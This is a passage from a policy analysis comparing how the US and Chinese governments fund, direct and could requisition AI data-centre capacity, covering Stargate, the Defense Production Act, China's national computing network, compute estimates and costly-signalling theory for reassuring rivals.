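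Trump took credit for organising the project but did not explain what role the government might play, according to Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025). The next day Elon Musk, whom Trump had just appointed to cut government spending, said that the partners didn't have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman denied this. The dispute was about private money, and nobody suggested that the Treasury would make up a shortfall.

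OpenAI then looked for sites where it could build for itself. Borrowing was expensive for OpenAI, so it was cheaper for a company with better credit, such as Oracle, to sign the lease and rent the capacity to OpenAI, according to LongPort's *OpenAI's $500 billion "Stargate" plan remains stalled*. Many of the sites that OpenAI calls Stargate apparently have nothing to do with its joint venture with SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. By April 2026 OpenAI was describing Stargate as its own "long-term effort" to build compute. Trump had introduced Stargate as a company, but it had become closer to a brand, and the $500 billion was never a single organisation's budget.

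The companies also chose where to build. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank selected five sites in 2025 after reviewing more than 300 proposals from over 30 states. The seven American sites in Epoch AI's survey had reached very different stages:

| Site | Planned power | Owner of the chips | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | Operating in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | Construction well under way in October 2026 |
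| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | No computing power online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Some land cleared in February 2026 |

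Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that Abilene now has the computing power of about a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and that it cost $31.2 billion. Nearly two years into a four-year plan, Abilene is the only one of the seven sites operating, and it accounts for about an eighth of their total planned power. Its cost is about 6 percent of $500 billion, but that excludes money already spent on the unfinished sites. Abilene ranks third among AI data centres in the United States by power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, behind sites owned by SpaceXAI and Amazon.

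Outsiders have found even this famous site difficult to measure. Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's operating capacity in April 2026 at 0.6 gigawatts, then cut the estimate to 0.3 within a week. Counting chips from satellite photographs and company statements may be easier than learning what the chips run, but the count can still be off by a factor of two.

### Delays and local permits

The Stargate sites are taking longer and costing more than competitors' sites, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. One distinctive choice was to build power plants beside the data centres, which the developers thought would be faster than waiting for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, that wait had grown from two years to as much as seven. Financing was also a problem. Oracle's shares fell 5.4 percent after the Financial Times reported in December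 2025 that the company had lost its main backer for a $10 billion data centre in Michigan, according to The Daily Upside.

OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. One of its executives said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft then arranged to use a 900-megawatt site next door. It is ordinary commercial behaviour for one company to give up an expansion and another to move in beside it, although a state programme can also change its plans for a site.

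On 19 November 2026, Texas gave the developer supplying power to the Shackelford County campus a permit for 620 gas engines. The developer's earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needed, and the state had just ended a two-month pause in approving such plants. Thomas (2026) also reports, in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits until Texas had new safeguards. Even if Stargate is a national strategy, a governor may be able to delay one of its largest sites.

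OpenAI's plans have kept growing. In April 2026, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. "Securing" capacity means arranging for it, and most of it did not yet exist. In August, OpenAI leased a campus of another 10 gigawatts from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, 2026). Kuehn and Chawla argue in *Behind the Billions* that the decisive measure is how quickly such commitments become working capacity. A Chinese planner who treated the 20 announced gigawatts as already running would overestimate OpenAI's strength many times over.

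### What has Washington ordered?

At the Stargate launch, Trump promised to help the project through emergency declarations. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, directing federal agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects. In July 2025 he added an order on permits for data centres. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order offers faster environmental reviews and directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also opens federal land, including suitable parts of military bases, to developers.

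Six days before he left office, Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres. Trump revoked it in July, but his own order also offered federal land. Both parties evidently see a national interest in the build-out, so a rival would be wrong to attribute the policy to one president's enthusiasm. But both orders left companies to decide whether to apply, so they offer help without directing anyone. A government might issue such orders to pursue either growth or dominance.

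In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to propose data centres at five of its bases. A company might want such a site only for its space and power, and it could serve ordinary customers from there. However, a data centre on a base would need less preparation for secret work, so a foreign analyst could reasonably watch it more closely than one elsewhere.

The Genesis Mission is much closer to state direction. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and his order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department chooses the research problems and runs the platform, with companies as partners. But the order made the work depend on money from Congress and gave the department no authority over what Amazon or Meta builds for its own customers.

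The government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, using grants that Intel had already won or expected. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories. This right is similar to the special shares that Kot lists as a sign that a state can influence a company, because it discourages Intel from giving up that majority. In December the Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up working on lasers for chipmaking.

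These stakes are good evidence that Washington is steering where companies make chips. They are much weaker evidence that it is steering the construction of data centres, because Intel makes few of the chips that train leading AI models. Washington has taken no comparable stake in the four companies that spend the most.

When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he said that the United States would receive 25 percent of the sales. A government using its companies only to dominate China would not usually let them strengthen China's data centres in return for a commission. Washington also sometimes restricts what companies sell. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. This counts as state direction, since Anthropic had to turn away customers, but a state rushing for supremacy might have been expected to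 urge the company on rather than hold it back.

### The argument over a federal backstop

A *backstop* is a promise to cover a loss if a borrower cannot pay. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government guarantee could make loans for data centres cheaper. Taxpayers would have carried part of the risk. Many people objected, and within hours Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that she had chosen her words badly.

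David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one of the leading American developers failed, others would take its place. This suggests that he did not see OpenAI as the instrument of a national plan, though he may still have wanted the American industry as a whole to win. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

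In an October letter to the White House, however, OpenAI had asked for other help. It proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and offering grants, loans or guarantees to manufacturers of power grid equipment. Altman said this differed from rescuing OpenAI because supporting American factories would benefit many companies. The proposal would still have moved part of the cost of AI data centres to taxpayers.

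Later in November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. The government thus lent money to a supplier that a data-centre company needed, though it did not guarantee a data centre itself. A search limited to payments to AI developers would miss this support. The loan equals only about two days of Microsoft's own spending.

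### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the start of the Korean War. It gives the government a way to put its orders ahead of everyone else's:

1. An official places a *rated order*, which marks the purchase as necessary for national defence.
2. The company generally has to accept the order if it normally supplies that product or service, and it may not charge more than it charges other customers.
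3. The company fills the rated order first, even if this delays its other work.
4. The act protects the company from liability to the customers it has kept waiting.

The Pentagon can place rated orders without the president declaring an emergency. It places roughly 300,000 in a typical year, nearly all of them routine. Anyone who deliberately disobeys one can face a fine or up to a year in prison. Suppose the invented data centre with 100,000 chips were in the United States. If the Pentagon wanted to use 60,000 of them in a crisis, it could probably place a rated order, because the company already sells computing time.

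But the Pentagon would be a paying customer with priority and would not own the data centre. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

Other parts of the act let the government lend money, promise purchases and demand information. In an October 2023 order, Biden used the power to demand information to make companies report on the training of very powerful models and on large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, the day before he announced Stargate. Those reports would have been a useful start on a central register of the country's AI compute if he had wanted one in order to command it.

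In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted permission for every lawful use and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might use the act to compel it, or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

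Anthropic refused. Hegseth let the deadline pass without invoking the act and excluded the company instead. He may have doubted that he would win in court. The law is much clearer about the Pentagon's power to have its orders filled first than about any power to make a company change what it sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for a service it doesn't perform, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without those limits. A judge might have decided, however, that Claude was the same product under different terms.

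So a foreign government has a sound reason to count American commercial compute as available to the Pentagon in a war. It has a weaker reason to assume that the Pentagon could also use every American model with its safeguards removed. Hegseth's threat matters even though he did not carry it out, because other companies now know what might happen to them if they refuse. In that respect, the episode is better evidence of state steering than anything in the companies' accounts.

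### A bet that a government could welcome

Borrowing, falling share prices and price cuts are what one would expect if companies were betting on future customers. A government might welcome that bet, since success would give the country a larger AI industry. Even if the bet failed, shareholders and lenders would bear most of the loss, and the data centres would stay in the country, where the government could use a rated order to get priority access to them. Similarly, investors who laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s lost fortunes, but other people later used the cable.

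AI data centres would leave a government with less durable assets. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which can last up to 40. A government that took over failed data centres would get buildings and power lines, but would soon need to find the money to replace the ageing chips.

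Private losses show that the build-out depends on investors' patience, which a government bent on supremacy could not rely on for long. Those losses cannot settle whether Washington has a plan for dominance. If demand fell and companies began cancelling orders, Washington would have to decide whether to pay for the work to continue. A rival could learn more about Washington's aims from that decision than from the accounts of companies that can still raise money on their own.

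## Who pays for and directs China's computing network

American companies usually choose a site for a data centre and then ask the government for help. In China the central government chose the regions first, and companies then decided whether to build in them. This makes state direction easier to see in China, but it's less clear how much of the building happens because of the plan, and who loses money if the plan is wrong.

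### From western data centres to a national network

The network grew out of the East Data, West Compute programme, which began in February 2022. Most Chinese customers for computing are in the crowded east, where land and electricity are expensive, but the north and west have plenty of both. Officials named eight regions as national hubs and chose ten clusters within them where data centres would concentrate. Distant hubs could handle work that can wait, such as training a model or rendering a film, while work that needs an instant answer would stay near its users.

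In 2023 the government extended the programme into a plan for one national computing network. An official action plan for linking compute describes the approach as "market-led, government-promoted" and sets a goal of connecting most publicly available capacity by 2028, using common standards.

In April 2026, a top-level decision made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, explained the choice by saying the six networks would raise domestic demand in the short term and later help to modernise the economy. Grouping computing with utilities and logistics looks more like economic stimulus than a race to AGI, although a government can pursue both.

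Xinhua describes the current layout as "8+10+3": the eight hubs, the ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. More than 70 high-speed routes link the main hubs and regions. A customer's job moves through the network roughly like this:

1. The customer asks for a certain amount and type of computing.
2. Software looks for a connected data centre with suitable free capacity.
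3. The customer's data travel there by optical fibre. A signal between any two of the eight hubs takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese state news site.
4. The data centre runs the job, returns the result and charges for it.

Huanqiu's examples of users include a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing and a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs. An executive at a company that runs a core site in Zhengzhou told Guiyang Daily that sharing work between centres had raised their utilisation from under 50 percent to full capacity. The executive has an interest in the network's success, but the claim fits the network's purpose of finding customers for existing machines.

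In June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent", or AI, computing capacity, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. The figure covers the whole country, so it includes machines that the platform doesn't sell and the government doesn't own. It measures what the chips could do at full speed, and some of them may be idle.

Xinhua doesn't give the numerical precision behind the figure, which matters because a chip does more calculations per second when each one is less precise. An H100 reaches roughly a thousandth of an exaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If the official figure uses the same precision, China's total equals about 2.2 million H100s, or a little over twice the capacity of OpenAI's campus at Abilene. If it uses 8-bit arithmetic, the total equals about half as many H100s.

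The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from the 1,590 it records for 2025. That requires growth of about 44 percent a year, much slower than the latest rate. Officials may expect to beat the target, as they often have with clean energy, but a government in a desperate hurry would probably have set a higher one.

### Is there a $295 billion plan?

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed people, that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan for linked data centres. These people said discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The NDRC and the finance ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

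The earlier total that Trivium China pointed to came with guidelines on data infrastructure, which officials said would drive about 2 trillion yuan of investment. Investment that a policy "drives" can include money that companies spend in response to it. Bloomberg's sources described something narrower, a programme that the state would mainly finance itself. Officials had not confirmed that financing.

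They have since published two larger figures:

| Date | Source of the figure | Amount over five years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three government agencies | About 2 trillion yuan | All investment driven by the data infrastructure guidelines |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | About 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | A data-centre network, without the spending of private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent |
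| July 2026 | NDRC | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | New direct investment in computing networks |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) | Information infrastructure, including mobile, fibre and satellite networks |

In October China Money Network (2026), summarising a CNN report, mentioned a "$560 billion plan" for information infrastructure. This is almost certainly the ministry's 3.8 trillion yuan, which Ma (2026), in *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, converts to $566 billion. The October figure includes phone masts and satellites, and it covers private companies that the June figure leaves out, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that Beijing nearly doubled its AI plan in four months.

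The ministry's plan gives an equivalent total of 3.7 trillion yuan for 2021–25, and the "$560 billion plan" is less than 3 percent larger than that. The headline figure is therefore poor evidence of a sudden mobilisation, although spending on AI could still rise much faster because companies may now need less money for 5G.

The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan is harder to reconcile with the other totals, because it covers only computing networks yet exceeds the ministry's total for a wider range of infrastructure. The ministry counts only investment by telecom carriers and large internet companies, so the NDRC presumably adds other investors, such as firms that build data centres and rent them out. The totals overlap heavily, so adding the three dollar figures in the table to get $1.45 trillion would count some data centres three times.

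### Whose money is it?

According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), an NDRC spokesperson said that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises and would leave enormous room for private capital. This can be consistent with Bloomberg's report, whose sources expected government bonds and state investment funds to supply most of the 2 trillion yuan, because state-owned companies are also enterprises. The 4 trillion yuan could include the whole state programme and a similar amount from private companies, though Xinhua gives no breakdown.

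Spending by the state telecom firms in Bloomberg's account, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, is hard to classify as public or private. The firms earn much of their income from phone and internet customers and have outside shareholders, but the state is the controlling owner and would bear most of the loss if a data centre stood empty.

The central government also invests in AI companies. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a national AI fund that started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek. Zhang thinks the aim is to coordinate a whole supply chain. For example, if DeepSeek designs its models to run well on Huawei's chips, other developers have more reason to buy those chips.

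Local subsidies are smaller but give companies a reason to choose one city over another. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year for AI and computing. Lian (2026) reports that 50 million yuan of this pays for vouchers that customers can spend on computing, and that the city has also set up a 3 billion yuan investment fund. Jiujiang, in the south-east, offers computing subsidies and electricity rebates. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that the city's 2 billion yuan fund had already paid out more than half its money.

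Private companies spend far more than that. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies, which include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, would spend $70 billion on data centres in 2026. Introl is a data-centre contractor and would benefit from a boom, but if the projection is about right, these companies would spend more that year than the reported state programme's average of $59 billion a year.

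Bank loans also make it hard to separate private funding from state funding. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that major Chinese banks were rapidly increasing their lending to technology firms, some by around 30 percent. The state controls the largest banks, so a private company may own a data centre while a state bank would lose much of the money if the project failed.

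### A shareholder that rarely has control

In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined how the Chinese state invests in, regulates and buys from private AI companies. They studied 15 companies that the science ministry had named as AI "national champions", using company charters, contracts, annual reports and policy documents. In December 2024 the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17 percent, and ten of them, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state ownership. The largest stake was 41.6 percent, in the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

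A stake can bring influence without control. A subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to buy 15 percent of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and later held about 12 percent. The subsidiary could nominate a director to a committee that advises on strategy and major investments, but it promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

Cheng and Lim also describe *golden shares*, tiny stakes, often 1 percent, that can carry a veto over investments or senior appointments. A fund under China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The 6.17 percent average misses such arrangements because it generally covers parent companies, and a 1 percent holding would barely change it even if included.

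Personal ties are harder to interpret. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in China's national legislature or its main political advisory body. Officials can use these positions to tell founders what they want, but founders can also use them to lobby officials. American technology investors have entered government too, and Xiao Qian has pointed to David Sacks as an example.

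Cheng and Lim conclude that the state guides private AI companies mainly through incentives and negotiation, and that founders usually run the business. They caution that public documents don't show every channel of influence. They also suggest that Beijing keeps its stakes low partly to protect companies from foreign suspicion and sanctions. If so, the absence of state shareholders is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because officials may have avoided taking stakes that foreigners would check for.

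State shareholding also no longer clearly distinguishes China from the United States. Zhang notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing government stakes in OpenAI and other American developers.

Few of the 15 companies are major builders of data centres, so the study is better evidence about Chinese AI companies in general than about the build-out. The evidence about chips is more direct: Bloomberg's sources said that at least 80 percent of the technology in the planned network, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Many operators would probably buy more from Nvidia if they could choose freely, so a rule requiring Chinese suppliers would direct their purchases in a way that a fast permit does not.

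### Wuhu, Ulanqab and the empty racks

Location is weaker evidence of state direction, because the places the government chose also suit companies. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is the best-known example. Wind and solar power costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour in the region, cool air provides much of the cooling for the machines, and a signal reaches Beijing within five milliseconds.

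Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) lists Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Apple among the companies with computing facilities in Ulanqab. Apple has no evident reason to join a Chinese bid for supremacy, so its presence suggests that a company could choose the city for its own convenience. A Chinese company might also have political reasons.

National planners also reward the choice. According to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), hubs receive investment and better network connections but must meet strict targets for clean power and for the share of data centre capacity in use.

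Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze and one of the ten clusters, shows local ambition within the national plan. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that data centres run by Huawei and the three big state telecom firms were replacing rice fields on an island there, and that 15 companies had invested a total of 270 billion yuan ($37 billion) in the city. Wuhu offered to cover up to 30 percent of the companies' AI chip costs. The site is close to Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing, so its data centres can respond quickly to users there. A national planner, a mayor seeking investment and a company seeking customers could all favour Wuhu for different reasons.

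The same newspaper reported that data centres in remote provinces had left valuable chips underused because they lacked customers and technical staff. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium attributes this to local governments racing to meet targets for digital development, often without checking whether anyone would use the machines or whether the grid could power them. Some investors cared even less about computing. MIT Technology Review found in March 2025 that developers had used AI data centres to obtain cheap land, loans and subsidised electricity, and that some had resold the electricity.

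Some of these centres did very little computing, though each had official approval, public money and a place in a national programme, and would look alarming on a foreign analyst's map. They are good evidence that the Chinese state encouraged too much building in places, but they do little to show that it was assembling a single computing system to beat the United States.

Demand has grown since. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) reports that China's daily use of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models process, passed 140 trillion in March 2026, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier. Even so, 260,000 of the 720,000 server racks in Ulanqab's main technology zone were not operating in October, according to Zhang Yiyi's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026). Some of them may just have been new and waiting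 for equipment.

Local governments are still competing for projects, although Beijing has begun to warn against overbuilding. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan for a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island at Shatian, a small coastal town in the south. Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre. Its 15,000 petaflops would equal about 15,000 H100s if the figure uses 16-bit arithmetic. The investment would be large for a county but small for a leading AI developer.

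### What the state could take over

Americans who worry about Chinese companies often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support and assist intelligence work in accordance with the law. A 2021 law also requires them to cooperate when police or security agencies need data. These duties could expose a cloud company's customers to spying, but it is less clear that they would allow the state to order the company to turn over 60,000 chips to the army.

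The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is more relevant. It works in steps:

1. The standing committee of the national legislature decides that a threat to the country requires mobilisation.
2. If official reserves cannot meet the need in time, local and higher governments may requisition civilian equipment, facilities and premises.
3. The owners must hand them over.
4. The government must return what it can after use and compensate the owners for losses.

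A data centre would fit the law's broad definition of civilian resources. The law allows requisition, which the American Defense Production Act no longer does. But mobilisation would be a serious and probably public step, so it would give other countries some warning.

In peacetime the Chinese government would have easier methods. It could instruct state telecom firms, which it controls, or buy capacity from private companies as any customer can. It could also pressure a company informally. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. A Chinese executive who remembers this would probably find it harder to refuse the army than Anthropic did to refuse the Pentagon.

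The computing network could make a takeover even easier. The industry ministry's plan calls for automatic monitoring of computing capacity and for matching supply with demand, so officials would have a much better idea of which chips were free. One sentence in the plan also calls for military and civilian standards to become more interchangeable in fields that include computing networks. Common standards would make it easier to connect the network's machines to military systems, though that sentence doesn't prove that the army has a claim on the machines.

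Large training runs work best on similar chips close together, but the network joins many types of chip in centres that local governments built to different standards. Introl describes a Chinese test network linking 40 cities that reportedly works at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. If that held for training the largest models, scattered capacity would be far more useful to a government trying to move quickly. The ministry's plan also calls for individual clusters of 100,000 chips or more, which suggests that the ministry doesn't want to rely on scattered capacity.

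Beijing could therefore do more in an emergency than payment and ownership suggest. Foreign planners have good reason to treat Chinese commercial compute as available to the state, and somewhat better reason than Chinese planners have to treat American commercial compute the same way. This judgment rests on the state's power over companies, so it would hold even if every data centre in Ulanqab had been built for profit.

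### Which country has more compute?

Epoch AI put the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China at about 15 percent in 2025. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) quotes figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, that put China ahead, with 39 percent of "intelligent" computing capacity to 31 percent for the United States.

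The two organisations counted different things. Epoch AI compiled a list of about 500 large AI clusters from public information and added up their performance. It estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so its percentages are shares of a sample. CAICT tries to estimate everything in a country, and has generally done so by multiplying several years' shipments of AI servers by their rated speed. Some invented numbers show how both could be right about what they measured:

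| Number of chips | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| In large clusters | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| In smaller data centres | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| In use | 540,000 | 400,000 |

A has five times as many large clusters as B, but B has more chips in total. If half of B's chips are idle, A does more computing. Large clusters matter most to someone worried about who will train the most powerful model first, while the national total matters more for bringing AI into factories and offices, which Beijing says it wants to do.

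Each method also has its own bias. Epoch AI can miss a Chinese cluster if its owner keeps quiet, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to restricted chips. For some sites, it can check companies' claims against satellite photographs. At a campus of the Chinese data-centre company VNET, for example, it tracked the cooling equipment building by building and estimated the site's computing power at 123,000 H100s in May 2026. CAICT's method includes small and obscure data centres, but it can count old or idle machines at full capacity.

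The claim that China is ahead is hard to reconcile with the official total for June 2026. If 2,185 exaflops is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, Abilene alone now has almost half as much computing power as all of China had then. This isn't conclusive, because China's total could be much larger if the exaflops were measured at a higher precision, but Epoch AI's ranking looks much more plausible for now.

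The number of buildings is less useful than either estimate. Qian and Liu cite 5,381 data centres in the United States and about 449 in China, a ratio of 12 to one. In those figures, a company's server room counts the same as a campus that uses as much electricity as a city.

### Does America invest 23 times as much?

The AI Index's ratio of 23 to one for 2025 compares private investment in AI companies, which is mainly money that investors put into firms such as OpenAI. It leaves out the Chinese public money that Cai Cuihong mentioned, as well as what established companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba spend on their own data centres. A few huge funding rounds can also change the ratio quickly. For 2023, Qian and Liu quote figures of $67.2 billion against $7.8 billion, a ratio of only about nine to one.

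Capital spending is a better measure of the build-out. The four largest American spenders expect to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026, about ten times the $70 billion that Goldman Sachs projected for Chinese internet companies. Adding the reported state programme's yearly average of $59 billion to the Chinese figure lowers the ratio to a little under six. Using the NDRC's broader figure of 4 trillion yuan instead, spread evenly over five years, also gives a ratio of about six.

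These ratios are rough because the American total is not all for AI and the Chinese state programme may never take the form Bloomberg described. Bloomberg also notes that data centres generally cost less to build in China, although American companies can buy better chips.

A six-to-one lead is still very large, but it would worry a Chinese planner less than a 23-to-one lead. An American official who heard only about a $560 billion Chinese plan, or a 39 percent share of the world's compute, might think the United States was about to lose the lead it still has. People seeking money from either government have a reason to quote the more frightening figure.

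## Whether a government can credibly disown private build-out

Suppose an American president told China's leader that Microsoft's data centres were simply Microsoft's business. The evidence on who pays for them would mostly support the president. But a president who planned to use those data centres to dominate China would want to say the same thing, so China's leader would learn little from it.

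A *costly signal* is an act that conveys the sender's intentions because it requires a sacrifice, which a statement alone does not. For the president's words to be credible, an honest government would have to back them with a sacrifice that a dishonest one would be unwilling to make.

The president would also have to give some assurance about the future. Even if the US government does not direct the companies now, a rival that fears domination will want to know whether the government might take over the companies' machines later.

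### Four kinds of costly signal

The theory started as an account of threats. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can *tie their hands* with a commitment that would lose them support at home if they broke it, or *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. (James Fearon also contributed to the RAND collection on AGI.)

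Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these were only half of the possibilities. A sender can pay now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender goes on to do. That makes four combinations:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later behaviour? | Example about data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises that the military will not claim priority at commercial data centres unless another country attacks |
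| Sunk costs | Now | No | A government builds an expensive laboratory for testing AI models |
| Installment costs | Later | No | A government commits itself to paying every year for accounts of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers the cost by keeping its word | A government places chips in a neutral country, which may seize them if the government breaks its word |

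The chip accounts come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study of AI and costly signals by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The idea of chips in a neutral country comes from Patell and Guest.

A single act can combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. One weakness of installment costs is that the sender may stop incurring them. Biden's order that companies report on large computing clusters, for example, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it.

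In December 2017, Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied the kind of signal and its cost, on a scale from 0 to 10, then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. The answers ran from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely), with these averages:

| Signal | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
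|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Each row is a separate experiment with its own wording, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A cheap signal was more convincing than a free one only when the sender could recover the cost by keeping its word. For installment costs, even the difference between a free signal and an expensive one could be due to chance. If governments react the same way, a token gesture towards Beijing would probably achieve nothing. But the participants were Americans judging threats between imaginary countries, and Chinese officials judging a promise from Washington might respond differently.

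### Why burning money would not reassure a rival

Fearon and Quek mostly asked how a state could prove that it would fight, whereas Patell and Guest ask how the United States could prove that it would not exploit a decisive strategic advantage. They find that sunk costs are a poor way to prove this, for reasons that can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that China will attack unless Washington sends a signal, and that the United States would lose 10 units in the war. A restrained American government would gain nothing from dominating China, while an aggressive one would gain 100.

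- The restrained government would pay up to 10 for the signal. Beyond that, the signal would cost more than the war.
- The aggressive government would pay up to 110, because it would avoid a war that costs 10 and go on to gain 100.

The aggressive government could therefore copy any signal that the restrained one was willing to send, so China would learn nothing about Washington's intentions from seeing it spend the money. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since Washington would pay them however it later behaved.

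Tying hands and reducible costs work differently because they can make domination itself less rewarding. In the example, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 100 to deter even the aggressive government. China would then not need to know which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant United States would need them less. Patell and Guest think its reputation would still matter somewhat, though probably not enough.

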